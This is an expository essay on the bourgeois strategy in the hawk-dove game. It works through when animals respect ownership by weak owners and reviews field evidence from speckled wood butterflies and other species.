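# The bourgeois strategy and whether respect for ownership extends to weak owners

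## The hawk-dove game and why respect for owners can be stable

The bourgeois strategy is a rule of behaviour for contests over a resource, such as a nest site or a patch of ground. An individual fights to keep a resource it already holds and gives way if another holds it. In the 1970s the British biologist John Maynard Smith and his co-workers showed that once a population follows this rule, no rival behaviour can spread through it, as long as the harm from injury outweighs the value of the resource. This stability does not depend on police or courts, but the usual form of the result assumes that the two sides fight equally well. It therefore leaves open whether the rule is still stable when the owner is helpless.

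*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) mentions a hypothesis, familiar to legal scholars, that modern property law has roots in evolutionary biology, and presents the bourgeois strategy as the famous explanation of animal territories. But property law also protects small children and people in hospital, who could not win a fight over their belongings. An account of ownership that works only between equals would not explain why they are protected.

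Possession is physical control of a thing. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) defines ownership as respect for possession, which means that others leave the thing alone even when they could take it. A snail in its shell possesses the shell, but it owns the shell only if some rival could have taken it and held back.

### Hawks and doves

Many animals have weapons that could kill a rival of their own species but seldom use them to the full. The common explanation in the mid-twentieth century was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and George Price proposed in 1973 that restraint could benefit the individual, depending on what others did. Maynard Smith (1974) developed the idea in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, using tools that economists had built for human conflicts. In his version, natural selection takes the place of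 reason. A strategy is an inherited pattern of behaviour, and its payoff is the change it makes to an animal's expected number of offspring.

In the simplest game, two animals compete for a resource worth V. V is the difference between winning and losing, so if an animal that loses a contest for a wood can still breed in a hedgerow, V is the value of the wood minus that of the hedgerow. A "hawk" escalates and fights until it wins or is injured. A "dove" displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. The loser of a fight bears an injury cost C. Opponents are evenly matched, so when two hawks meet, each has half a chance of gaining V and half a chance of losing C. When two doves meet, they only display, and each wins half the time.

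| Payoff to the individual on the left | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Which behaviour should a biologist expect to find? Maynard Smith's answer was the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a behaviour that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to an individual that plays I against an opponent that plays J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

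- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, nearly every opponent plays I, so the first line compares how well the two strategies do against I. If they tie, the outcome depends on the occasional meetings with J, which the second line covers. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) point out in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that a proof of stability holds only for a specified set of alternatives, so a behaviour outside that set might still spread.

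With V = 4 and C = 10, a population of doves averages 2 per contest, the highest average any population can reach, because no one is ever injured. But a single hawk among doves gets 4 every time, twice the doves' average, so hawks spread. Pure dove is never stable, whatever the values of V and C, because V is always more than V/2.

A population of hawks is unstable for a different reason, and only if C exceeds V. Hawks who meet only other hawks average (4 − 10)/2 = −3. A lone dove among them runs from every fight and scores 0, which is better than −3. If V exceeded C, two hawks would gain on average from fighting, and a population of hawks would be stable. From here on, C is larger than V, because restraint needs no special explanation when fights are not ruinous.

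Because neither pure strategy is stable, the population settles at a mix of the two. Let p be the share of hawks. A hawk's average payoff is p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove's is (1 − p)V/2. The two are equal when p = V/C. Below that share hawks do better and increase, and above it doves do better, so the population returns to it from either side. A population of identical individuals, each escalating with probability V/C, gives the same result. In the example, hawks make up 40 per cent of the population and both types average 1.2. This is 0.8 less than the average in an all-dove population, because 16 per cent of contests pair two hawks and in each of these one hawk suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by 10.

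### Letting ownership decide

So far nothing has distinguished the two animals, but in most real contests one of them got there first. That animal is the owner, and the other is the challenger (biologists usually write "intruder"). If both know which is which, a strategy can depend on the role. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, gives the bourgeois strategy as "If owner, Hawk; if intruder, Dove".

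Suppose everybody follows the bourgeois strategy, and each individual is owner in half of its contests and challenger in the other half. The table shows the payoff to a rare individual in this population under each of four rules, again with V = 4 and C = 10. An individual following the anti-bourgeois strategy gives way as owner and fights as challenger.

| Rule of the rare individual | As owner | As challenger | Average |
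|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Anti-bourgeois | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

In an all-bourgeois population, each individual keeps what it has and gives way to other owners, so no fights occur and the average payoff is 2, the same as in the all-dove population. A hawk in this population does equally well as owner, since challengers give way to it, but when it challenges, every owner fights back, and a fight is worth −3 on average. A dove avoids that loss but loses half the value of what it owns by not defending it. For any V and C, the hawk's average is (3V − C)/4, which is below the bourgeois average of V/2 exactly when C is greater than V. The dove's average of V/4 is always below V/2. Bourgeois is therefore an ESS under the same condition that made pure hawk unstable.

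The table's individual columns show something that the averages hide and that will matter for weak owners: the bourgeois rule is the best choice in each role separately. An animal that spent its whole life as a challenger would still do better to give way (0) than to attack (−3). Respect in this game therefore depends on the expected loss from fighting, not on the challenger expecting to be an owner next time.

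Once animals can recognise ownership, the earlier mixture of 40 per cent hawks is no longer stable, because it fails the second condition of the ESS definition. Hawk and dove each earn 1.2 against the mixture, so a bourgeois newcomer, which plays hawk half the time and dove the other half, also earns 1.2. But bourgeois individuals average 2 against one another, whereas an individual that ignores roles and escalates 40 per cent of the time averages only 0.8 against a bourgeois opponent, so the convention spreads even if few individuals follow it at first.

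The result also holds without fighting. Maynard Smith's 1974 argument concerned contests of pure display, in which whoever waits longer wins, but waiting lowers both sides' payoffs. Maynard Smith observed that rational beings would agree to toss a coin instead of waiting. Animals cannot make such an agreement, but a label that both can see, such as first or later arrival, can replace the coin, provided each animal carries either label equally often. If the first arrival is ready to wait until its losses exceed the resource's value, V, and the later one leaves at once, each gains V/2 on average. Without the label, the stable pattern is a random spread of waiting times, and the losses from waiting reduce the average gain to zero.

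### A difference that affects nothing

The coin-toss comparison works only if ownership has no bearing on the fight. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished three kinds of difference between contestants. One animal may have more to gain from the resource. One may be the better fighter, an ability called resource-holding potential (RHP), which covers size and weapons as well as temporary advantages such as a good position. Or the two may differ in a way that affects neither the value of the resource nor the odds of winning a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker called this third kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry.

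Maynard Smith and Parker wrote that "No example can be given" of this last kind of difference, one that affects neither strength nor value, since any actual difference probably has at least a slight effect on one or the other. They still had good reason to model it. A sceptic might accept that owners are a little stronger, or value their territory a little more, but object that such small differences could never explain why challengers back off so readily. That objection fails if a difference with no effect at all can settle contests. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that challengers can respect ownership even when owners have no advantage, though they did not deny that owners often have one.

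Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, went further, suggesting that biologists cited the 1976 paper so often partly because they hoped to prove it wrong. Field workers had made "great efforts" to show that territories are worth more to their owners. Sometimes they are, Maynard Smith conceded, but this is usually beside the point, as ownership would settle the contest anyway. That last step is too quick. The model establishes that a bare convention *could* do the job; which animals actually rely on one is a matter for observation. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, reported that the prevailing opinion among biologists had by then turned against the pure convention, because a close look usually turns up some consistent difference between owners and challengers. (Kokko and colleagues themselves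 thought the evidence inconclusive and set out to defend the idea.)

An example from Maynard Smith and Parker shows how hard it is to tell whether animals respect ownership itself. Great tits breed better in woodland than in hedgerows. When an experimenter removed a territory-holding male from a wood, a male from outside took his place, so there were males nearby that wanted the territory but had left it alone. They may have respected the first arrival, or the owner may have been bigger or older. The birds also spend the winter in flocks in the same area, so they may have already established who ranked above whom. All three explanations fit the observation, but only the first involves respect for ownership itself.

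### The reverse rule is just as stable

The same reasoning that supports the bourgeois strategy also supports its opposite. In a population of anti-bourgeois individuals, owners leave as soon as a challenger appears. Each individual gets 0 as owner and 4 as challenger, for an average of 2, and again nobody fights. A hawk has to fight challengers when it is the owner, and averages 0.5. A dove averages 1, and a bourgeois individual, which does the opposite of the population in both roles, averages −0.5. These are the figures from the earlier table with the roles exchanged, so the anti-bourgeois strategy is stable under the same condition, that C exceeds V.

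This is unsurprising if ownership is only a label. Kokko and colleagues remark that animals could equally well settle contests by having whichever one faces the sun give way. The model requires a visible difference between the contestants and a shared rule for which of them gives way. The rule a population adopts depends on its starting conditions, and in the model the first rule to become established is permanent.

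In nature, though, the two rules are not equally common. Animals of many species leave owners alone, while owners that simply give up their property to intruders are very rare. Something outside the basic game must favour owners, and researchers have considered several explanations.

One argument against the reverse rule is that it leads to an endless exchange of roles. An owner that gives up its territory becomes a challenger and displaces the next owner it meets, which then does the same. If every animal did this, none would stay in one place long enough to breed. Maynard Smith made this "infinite regress" argument in words in 1982, and Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and Tom Sherratt later turned it into a model. In their model, two animals meet again with a fixed probability, and both taking over a resource and giving it up carry a cost. If further meetings are likely enough and fights costly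 enough, the bourgeois rule becomes the only stable convention. Under other conditions the reverse rule survives, because its inefficiency for the population does not by itself give any individual a reason to behave differently.

Confusion over ownership may also help explain why the reverse rule, under which owners give way to challengers, is rare. An owner goes off to feed, a second animal finds the place empty and settles in, and when the first returns both act as owners. In a bourgeois population, this causes some fights that clear ownership would have prevented. Under the reverse rule, a challenger that mistakes itself for the owner gives way, so an actual owner that stands its ground will sometimes keep the resource without a fight, and standing firm becomes advantageous. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, found that such mistakes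 make it easier for bourgeois behaviour to evolve, in both single and repeated encounters. Earlier models of repeated encounters had produced this result only by assuming that owners are more likely to win fights. Summarising this work in *Complex Games* (2017), Mesterton-Gibbons concludes that endless role exchange and mistaken ownership can each help the bourgeois rule evolve, but that neither fully accounts for how rare its opposite is.

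Maynard Smith and Parker had suggested a simpler answer, which drops the assumption of perfect symmetry. Suppose the resource is worth somewhat more to the owner, who has explored the ground and perhaps built a nest there. In a waiting contest, both rules can still be stable once established. But if the population begins by ignoring ownership, a mutant that persists as owner and yields as challenger can invade, while one that does the opposite cannot. A small advantage to owners is enough to decide which rule becomes established, even if it is far too small to explain why challengers later give way without a struggle. This seems the most plausible of the explanations, though it means that respect for owners depends partly on a real difference between the parties.

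### Equal strength

This argument assumes that ownership changes neither the value of the resource nor the chance of winning an escalated fight. Maynard Smith's 1982 chapter introduces this as a temporary assumption, but later work has often kept the part about winning fights. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership*, for instance, varies how much each party holds but gives them equal fighting ability (RHP). Even then, its proposed strategy of restraint backed by retaliation is stable only when holdings are not too unequal.

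In the worked example, the assumption of equal strength affects only one payoff, the −3 that a hawk gets for attacking an owner. This payoff averages a gain of 4 and a loss of 10 at even odds, and it is the only reason attacking is worse than giving way. If the owner had no chance of winning, the attack would always be worth 4.

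## How weak an owner can be before respect breaks down

Somewhere between even odds and certain victory, the challenger's expected loss of 3 turns into a gain. To find the point, let q be the owner's chance of winning a fight. A challenger that attacks an owner who fights back gains V with probability 1 − q and suffers the injury cost C with probability q, so it can expect

(1 − q)V − qC.

A challenger that gives way gets 0. Respect for the owner therefore holds only if the expression is negative, which means

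q > V/(V + C).

With V = 4 and C = 10, the threshold is 4/14, or about 0.29. An owner that would win three fights in ten is just safe, since attacking it is worth −0.2. If the owner would win only one in four, attacking is worth 0.5, so it is no longer safe.

Only the ratio of C to V matters, so the table sets V at 1.

| Injury cost C | Chance of winning the owner needs | Payoff from attacking an equal owner | Payoff from attacking a helpless owner |
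|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| 9 | more than 0.1 | −4 | 1 |
| 99 | more than 0.01 | −49 | 1 |

The risk of serious injury can protect very weak owners. If losing a fight costs 99 times what the resource is worth, an owner that would win two fights in a hundred is safe. But the last column is the same in every row, because an owner with no chance of winning (q = 0) never injures an intruder. C then drops out of the calculation and attacking is worth V, so no injury cost is high enough to deter an attack.

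The V and C in the threshold are what the challenger stands to gain and lose. Matsumura and Kobayashi, in *A game model for dominance relations among group-living animals*, derived the same condition for contests between members of a group, such as macaques, and then let the two animals differ in their stakes. Provided the owner does fight, whether the challenger should attack doesn't depend on how badly the owner needs the resource or how much an injury would hurt it. A starving challenger may therefore attack an owner that an equally strong but well-fed one would leave alone.

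### When the smaller contestant wins

Maynard Smith and Parker had already found this condition in 1976, for differences in size rather than ownership. In their model, the larger animal wins a fight with probability x, which is more than one half. The obvious rule is that the smaller animal gives way, but the opposite rule is also stable if C/V is greater than x/(1 − x). The weak owner corresponds to the smaller animal, whose chance of winning is q = 1 − x. In terms of q, the condition is C/V > (1 − q)/q, which rearranges to q > V/(V + C).

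Maynard Smith and Parker called such rules "paradoxical". Nobody fights in a population that follows the rule, and a large animal that breaks it runs some risk of serious injury for a prize that is not worth the risk. Without that risk, the rule fails. Geritz (2011) gives the same thresholds in the lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* and points out that "stronger wins" is the only stable rule left once the stronger side is nearly sure to win.

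These calculations assume that each animal knows which of the two it is. Maynard Smith and Parker also analysed a case in which animals make mistakes about size. Half the population is large and half small. Each animal judges whether its opponent is larger than itself, equal or smaller, and is right two times in three. It may mistake a larger opponent for an equal, but never for a smaller one. If the larger animal wins two fights in three, the rule "fight opponents that look larger, give way to those that look smaller" is stable when the harm from injury is between 2.3 and 18 times the value of the resource. With perfect judgement the lower limit would be 2, and there would be no upper limit. The upper limit exists because two animals of the same size sometimes each mistake the other for the larger, so both fight. If injury is serious enough, these accidental fights make the rule unstable.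 If the larger animal always wins, the rule is not stable at any ratio of injury to value.

A rule that would be stable once established may still be unable to become established. Maynard Smith and Parker thought paradoxical rules unlikely in nature because wherever one is possible, the common-sense rule is possible too, and populations reach it from a wider range of starting points. For example, when V = 1, C = 9 and q = 0.15, the stable mixture in a population that ignores ownership is to escalate in one contest out of nine. An owner in this population does worse by escalating than by displaying, by about 0.39 per contest, and a challenger does better by the same amount. Selection therefore makes owners more timid and challengers bolder, until the stronger challenger always takes the resource. Respect for these same owners would have been stable had it already been the custom, because 0.15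 is above the threshold of 0.1.

In *Evolutionary parsimony*, André describes a similar process in more general terms, assuming that mutations of small effect usually come first, so evolution tends to take the simplest available step. In a hawk-dove contest where fighting harms one side slightly less, that side begins to escalate a little more often. This makes escalation less profitable for the other side, which escalates less, and so on until only the favoured side ever claims the resource. The process could produce respect for owners if owners in general have a small edge, but it produces the reverse if they are the weaker side.

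### Each role by itself

As in the game between equals, only the expected loss from attacking restrains a challenger, not the prospect of being a weak owner itself later. If V = 1, C = 9 and q = 0.05, attacking an owner is worth 0.5. In a population that respects owners, each individual gets 1 as owner and 0 as challenger. A mutant that defends what it owns but also attacks other owners still gets 1 as owner, because everyone else gives way to it, and it gets 0.5 as challenger. It averages 0.75 while the others average 0.5, so it spreads. Its descendants will eventually suffer from one another's attacks, but that doesn't prevent the initial spread.

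In *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Selten (1978) proved that if two opponents always have different roles, such as owner and challenger, an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure, meaning that it prescribes one definite action in each role and never a random choice. This holds even if the animals have incomplete information about each other's roles.

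Geritz gives a short proof that a rule is an ESS only if it is strictly the best choice for owners and strictly the best choice for challengers. Suppose challengers in a population would do exactly as well by departing from its rule. A mutant that departs from the rule only as a challenger then does as well as everyone else, even when it meets another mutant, because a challenger always faces an owner and mutant owners behave like any other owner. Selection therefore doesn't remove the mutant, and the original rule is not an ESS. Random choice can't be strictly best because, at equilibrium, an animal randomises only between actions that do equally well.

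Within the model, this rules out a stable custom of sparing weak owners only some of the time, such as nine times in ten. It also means that an owner exactly at the threshold is not safe, because the challenger has nothing to lose by attacking.

### Owners of different strengths

So far every owner has been equally weak. In a real population, owners vary in strength, and a challenger may see both who holds the resource and who is bigger. Hammerstein (1979), in *The role of asymmetries in animal contests*, modelled this situation. Each role in the model combines ownership, which doesn't affect the fight, with relative size, which does. Hammerstein concluded that ownership should settle the contest when the harm from fighting is large compared with the value of the prize.

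When two animals differ in size, either a large owner faces a small challenger or a small owner faces a large one. A rule has to specify the winner in each case, so there are four possible rules.

| Rule | Large owner, small challenger | Small owner, large challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Owner wins | Owner | Owner |
| Larger wins | Owner | Challenger |
| Smaller wins | Challenger | Owner |
| Challenger wins | Challenger | Challenger |

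If C exceeds V and the smaller animal's chance of winning is above V/(V + C), all four rules are stable. If its chance is below V/(V + C), only "larger wins" is stable. The first two rules agree about large owners, so an observer has to see whether small owners keep their property to tell which of the two a population follows.

Populations can also follow a rule between these two, under which the animal in the favoured role wins unless it is much weaker than its opponent. Matsumura and Kobayashi give the example of an animal in the favoured role that grows old and becomes somewhat weaker than a rival that has always given way to it. The rival goes on giving way, because even a fight it would probably win is not worth the risk. If the old animal declines far enough, the relationship must reverse. Past strength can thus protect a weakened owner for a while, but it does not change how weak the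 owner can become before the rival stops giving way.

They also consider animals that can divide the resource. Suppose both display and share it equally, but each fights if the other attacks. The stronger one then gains by attacking only if an attack is worth more than the V/2 it would receive anyway. To deter an attack, the weaker one needs a chance of winning of only V/(2(V + C)), half the usual threshold. With C = 9 and V = 1, this is 0.05. An animal too weak to keep the whole resource may therefore be able to keep half. But this arrangement is fragile. If a noticeable number of stronger animals start attacking, the weaker ones do better by giving way at once than by fighting back, and the population moves to a rule under which the stronger takes everything.

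A weak owner's best protection may be that challengers cannot always judge strength. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, found that an "owner wins" rule can become established even where strength and value matter, if owners tend to be the favoured side and a challenger cannot tell which owners are the exceptions. Suppose that V = 1 and C = 9, and that some owners are the challenger's equals and the rest are helpless, but all look alike. An attack gains 1 against a helpless owner and loses 4 on average against an equal one, so attacking at random brings a net gain on average only if more than four in five owners are helpless. Below that proportion, helpless owners are safe as long as challengers cannot identify them.

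### Would a weak owner really fight?

All of these results assume that an owner under attack fights back. Take V = 1, C = 9 and q = 0.15 again. If the owner will fight, an attack is worth 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5 to the challenger, so it stays away. But fighting is worth 0.15 − 7.65 = −7.5 to the owner, while running away is worth 0. If the owner can choose after it is attacked, it should run. The challenger then gets the resource without a fight, so the threat of one no longer deters it.

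Game theorists say that such an equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because it depends on a threat that nobody would want to carry out when the time came. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, make this criticism of an equilibrium in which one side vows never to concede and the other always gives up at once. If someone on the passive side held out, the aggressive side would no longer gain by keeping its vow.

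An owner as strong as its challenger has the same difficulty, since with the same V and C it would lose 4 on average by fighting. An owner gains by fighting back only if qV is greater than (1 − q)C, so q has to exceed C/(V + C), which here is 0.9. Raising the injury cost from 9 to 99 lowers the strength an owner needs to deter a challenger from 0.1 to 0.01, but it raises the strength the owner needs to profit from fighting from 0.9 to 0.99. A higher injury cost therefore makes the owner's threat to fight less believable. This problem applies to Maynard Smith's original result as much as to weak owners, although a weak owner has more to lose by carrying out the threat.

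The standard hawk-dove game avoids the problem because both animals choose at the same moment, so an owner cannot wait for an attack before deciding whether to fight. If challengers always give way, an owner does better by playing hawk, because it keeps the whole resource without having to fight, whereas an owner that plays dove gets half of it on average.

This changes if challengers sometimes attack by mistake. Let e be the proportion that do. An owner with q = 0.15 has an expected payoff of (1 − e) − 7.5e if it always fights and (1 − e)/2 if it plays dove. Fighting is better as long as e is below 1/16, compared with 1/9 for an owner as strong as its challenger. Weakness therefore makes always fighting less robust to mistakes, but not dramatically so.

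This comparison makes fighting look better than it is, because the owner's only alternative is to play dove and lose half the resource to challengers that would have given way. An owner could instead play "bully", a strategy Maynard Smith and Parker mention, which escalates but retreats when its opponent escalates in return. A bully that owns something keeps all of it from challengers that give way, and it avoids fighting those that do not. It does better than a true fighter whenever mistaken attacks occur. If one challenger in a thousand attacks by mistake, the difference is only 0.0075 per contest, but the fighter has no advantage to offset it.

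Against owners with q = 0.15, a challenger gains 1 from each bully and loses 0.5 on average to each fighter, so attacking is worthwhile once more than a third of owners are bullies. If the fighters were the challenger's equals, more than four fifths would have to be bullies. A custom of respecting ownership therefore breaks down with much less bluffing when it protects weak owners than when it protects equals.

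Parker and Rubenstein call what an animal does if it actually has to fight its "reserve strategy". In the contests they studied, the animal that persists longer wins, so the reserve strategy is how long an animal will persist before giving up. A rule that the weaker side wins can be stable only if the weaker side would persist long enough to make fighting too damaging for the stronger side. But when every animal follows the rule, none has to fight, so selection doesn't act on the reserve strategy and it can drift up or down by chance. Selection acts on it again when rare mutants, or animals that mistake their role, fight when they should retreat. Parker and Rubenstein found that selection then adjusts the reserve strategy to a level at which only the common-sense rule is stable, and the animal with the lower fighting ability gives way even if it is the owner.

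The conclusion depends on what the animals know. In Nalebuff and Riley's own model, each animal knows how much it wants the prize but not how much its opponent does. They proved that the contest then has a range of equilibria, including some in which one visibly distinct class of animals nearly always wins and the other nearly always concedes quickly. In these equilibria, members of the passive class that want the prize badly sometimes hold out, so the aggressive class has to carry out its threat to persist. The threat is credible because each animal persists only as long as is worthwhile given what it stands to gain. The proof does not require the two classes to value the prize equally, so in principle the side with less to gain could usually win. However, Nalebuff and Riley also found that if there is some chance that an animal, once in a fight, will never give up, the range shrinks to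 a single equilibrium, in which neither class has the advantage if the two are otherwise alike.

André argues that selection does not shape behaviour for situations that never arise, so models that rule out empty threats by assuming errors or rare mutants introduce the selection pressure artificially. But André does not think empty threats will persist either. Evolution seldom produces them, because a simpler change usually brings the same benefit. The two approaches disagree about the mechanism, but under both, an owner that would lose heavily by defending itself is unlikely to be respected.

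### Costs from outside the fight

None of these models includes a cost of taking that comes from anyone other than the owner. Adding one is simple. Let K be the expected cost that a challenger bears because of someone or something else, whether a court, an ally of the owner or the loss of a useful relationship. If the challenger bears K whenever it attacks, and the owner fights, an attack is worth

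(1 − q)V − qC − K.

The owner now needs a chance of winning greater than (V − K)/(V + C). With V = 1 and C = 9, a K of 0.5 lowers this threshold from 0.1 to 0.05. A harmless owner has no chance of winning (q = 0), so an intruder risks no injury and gains V − K by attacking. Such an owner is safe only if K exceeds V.

K is an average over all attempts. If the neighbours catch one taker in five and the rest lose nothing, the penalty must be more than five times the value of the thing to deter taking. A small, certain loss can deter taking as well as a large, unlikely one.

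The same condition covers many owners that could hurt a challenger. A challenger gets V − K from an owner that would run from an attack, however likely that owner would be to win a fight. The owner with q = 0.15 needs no outside help if it is certain to fight, but if it would give way, it needs a K greater than 1, just as a helpless owner does. Once K exceeds V, the challenger does better to stay away even from an owner that surrenders immediately, so the owner's threat to fight no longer has to be believable.

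Whoever imposes K then faces the same difficulty, because a court or an ally may also lose more than it gains by carrying out a threat. A challenger that expects this will treat K as small. Since V is what the thing is worth to the challenger, a K that protects a harmless owner's small holding may be too low to protect a large one.

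## Butterflies, spiders and wasps: does ownership or strength decide?

The best-known field test of the bourgeois strategy began by chance in the summer of 1976, when Nick Davies, who had just finished a doctorate on birds at Oxford, noticed male speckled wood butterflies chasing one another in nearby Wytham Woods. The males perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and watch for females. Davies wanted to know whether a newcomer becomes harder to evict the longer it has held a territory. He had already tried to find out with wagtails, but they were too hard to catch. The butterfly study appeared in 1978 with the subtitle "the resident always wins". Davies looked back on it in an interview that Sridhar published as *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018).

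Davies marked several hundred butterflies with felt-tip pens. When a second male flew into an occupied sunspot, the two flew in a spiral together for a few seconds and the intruder left. To check that intruders wanted the sunspots, Davies netted the owners. In every case a male came down from the canopy, settled in the empty sunspot and began to defend it. Davies then released the original owner. The newcomer won every contest, even if it had been there for only a minute or two and the original owner for several hours.

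Davies also tried to slip a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing, and succeeded five times. When the two males eventually met, they fought much harder than usual. Davies did not record which won.

Maynard Smith and Parker had already described a similar test, which they heard about from a colleague, Gilbert. Males of the Californian swallowtail *Papilio zelicaon* hold hilltops, where unmated females go to find them, and there are more males than hilltops. A newly arrived male normally retreats as soon as the occupant challenges it. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on its day off. After two weeks, Gilbert released both on the same day, and they had a long, physically damaging fight before one gave up.

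Both experiments are consistent with a convention of respecting ownership. If ownership normally decides who keeps a hilltop, two males that each count as the owner have no way to decide, so they fight. But a male that has held a hilltop for two weeks may also have learned that it is worth fighting for, and two males that can each hold a hilltop are probably well matched. Neither experiment involved an owner known to be weak.

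How quickly a newcomer gains the owner's advantage helps to separate a convention from learned value. Under a pure convention, a few minutes of possession should count as much as a few days, but if owners fight harder because they know what the place is worth, a newcomer's chances should improve gradually. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs from their territories, let other pairs move in, and then released the original residents. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win, so great tits do not settle contests by first arrival, or at least not by that alone. In the speckled wood butterfly, newcomers gained the owner's advantage almost immediately, which looked much more like a convention. Davies suggested that the species differ because a sunspot moves 20 or 30 metres across the forest floor in a day, which gives its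 owner no chance to learn the ground.

### What the retests changed

Stutt and Willmer proposed the first serious alternative in 1998, arguing that a male warms up by basking in its sunspot and that the warmer male wins. An owner that had spent time in a net would have cooled down, so Davies's procedure might have produced the result. Davies had tried to rule out such effects by releasing some owners into empty sunspots, which they quickly took back. This showed that captured males were willing to return, but with no rival present, it did not show that they could still win a contest.

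Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ran a series of experiments on two populations of speckled woods that differ in appearance. They ruled out both body heat and the convention as explanations for residents' success. Their results suggested that the more aggressive males end up as residents, and that each win makes the next one more likely. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* describes a later experiment that is consistent with this. Among males that had never held a territory, the more active ones tended to win, while age and body form had little influence.

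Observations without netting also contradicted Davies. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over sunspots in Sweden. Contests averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first days, far longer than the brief flights in Wytham. In their review *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) report that when an owner left for a while and another male moved in, the previous owner typically won the sunspot back. They also describe a cage experiment in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and won more often. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, concludes that researchers have disproved the bourgeois explanation in the speckled wood and other butterflies.

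The retests leave Davies's result unexplained. If owners were simply the better fighters, the ones Davies released should have won most of their contests, but they lost all of them. Perhaps capture weakened or discouraged them in some way other than cooling, or perhaps the butterflies in Wytham behaved differently that year. The summer was unusually sunny, and vacancies were so frequent that most canopy males eventually got a sunspot. Davies compared the sunspots to seats on a bus, since a male that gave way would soon find another. In the hawk-dove game, this means V was small (Alan Grafen later made a challenger's alternatives central to the theory). A small V lowers the strength an owner needs to be safe, so intruders could have left even if they had little to lose by fighting. In a 2016 interview with Sridhar, Davies still favoured this explanation for the short contests but had given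 up the idea of an arbitrary convention, and suspected that ownership usually goes with some real difference in fighting ability. Davies knew of no one who had repeated the work in Wytham.

Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, measured what a sunspot is worth to a male speckled wood. They released two males at the same time into a large outdoor cage with one big patch of sun, waited until one had clearly established itself there, and then added an unmated female. In 127 trials, the resident mated with the female 82 times and the other male 45 times, more than half as often. The difference, which is V here, is about 0.29 matings per female.

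This experiment also shows that a resident can "always win" even when rivals do not respect first arrival. Neither male had been there first. They fought at least three times, and the winner took the sunspot and won every later encounter with the same opponent. An observer who arrived after the fights would have seen an owner that intruders never displaced.

Takeuchi doubts that these butterflies are fighting over territory at all. They have no weapons, and no one has shown that a male can do real harm to an opponent that refuses to display. It is also unclear whether a male can tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. Takeuchi and co-workers therefore proposed that each male chases the other as a possible mate, and that the one that gives up first leaves. If they are right, the injury cost C is negligible and the hawk-dove game is a poor model of this species. *Reexamining Sexual and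 Species Recognition in Butterflies* applies the idea to a finding by Kaiser and co-workers that male speckled woods marked with a red spot won more contests than those marked with a green one. A red spot may make a male less attractive to its pursuer, which gives up sooner and so "loses". Davies had marked butterflies in several colours and later regretted not checking whether the colours mattered.

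### Strong animals accumulate as owners

The butterfly dispute illustrates a general difficulty in telling whether ownership or strength decides fights. Animals that fight well take territories from weaker ones and keep them, so after a while most owners are strong. They then win most of their fights even if no challenger respects ownership.

Kokko and colleagues built this process into a model. In one version, half of all newborns are strong, and a strong animal always beats a weak one. Once the population stabilises, 94 per cent of owners are strong, compared with 48 per cent of animals without territories. If these owners and challengers are paired at random, and equally strong animals have even chances, owners win about 73 per cent of fights solely because more of them are strong.

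Challengers in the model can also decide whether to fight. They cannot see how strong a particular owner is, but their behaviour has evolved to suit the average owner, and they attack in about 23 per cent of encounters. Owners therefore keep their territories in about 94 per cent of all encounters. Without differences in strength, challengers would attack in about 40 per cent. Kokko and colleagues take this to mean that differences in strength reinforce respect for owners but are not its only source.

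The 23 per cent can be stable in this model because the payoffs change with the animals' behaviour. When more challengers attack, more of them die, so those that wait face fewer competitors for the next vacancy. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive as attacking becomes more common, and the population can settle with challengers attacking only some of the time. Selten's proof seemed to rule out such a stable custom, but it assumes fixed payoffs.

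A population may also show no respect for ownership at all. Kokko and colleagues modelled a population of equally strong animals that all fought at first, and tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and chances of finding a territory. The population kept fighting in 398 cases, moved to full or partial respect in 592, and adopted the reverse rule in the other ten. The researchers point out that Kemp and Wiklund's butterflies could belong to a population without respect, since contests in those experiments always began at once. The owners won because of their own traits rather than because intruders held back.

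Removal experiments like Davies's help separate ownership from strength because they give the territory to an animal that did not have to win it from its owner. In the population with 94 per cent strong owners, a returning former owner would beat its replacement about 73 per cent of the time if both fought. Under a pure convention, it would never win. Davies's butterflies behaved as the convention predicts, while the Swedish ones were much closer to the result expected from fighting.

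Researchers also need to record encounters that end without a fight. In a study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish, Turner left out every case in which the intruder retreated without fighting, which was 95 per cent of the total. Leaving out these retreats can hide most of the respect for ownership in a population, though counting all of them can exaggerate it, because some intruders may only have been passing through.

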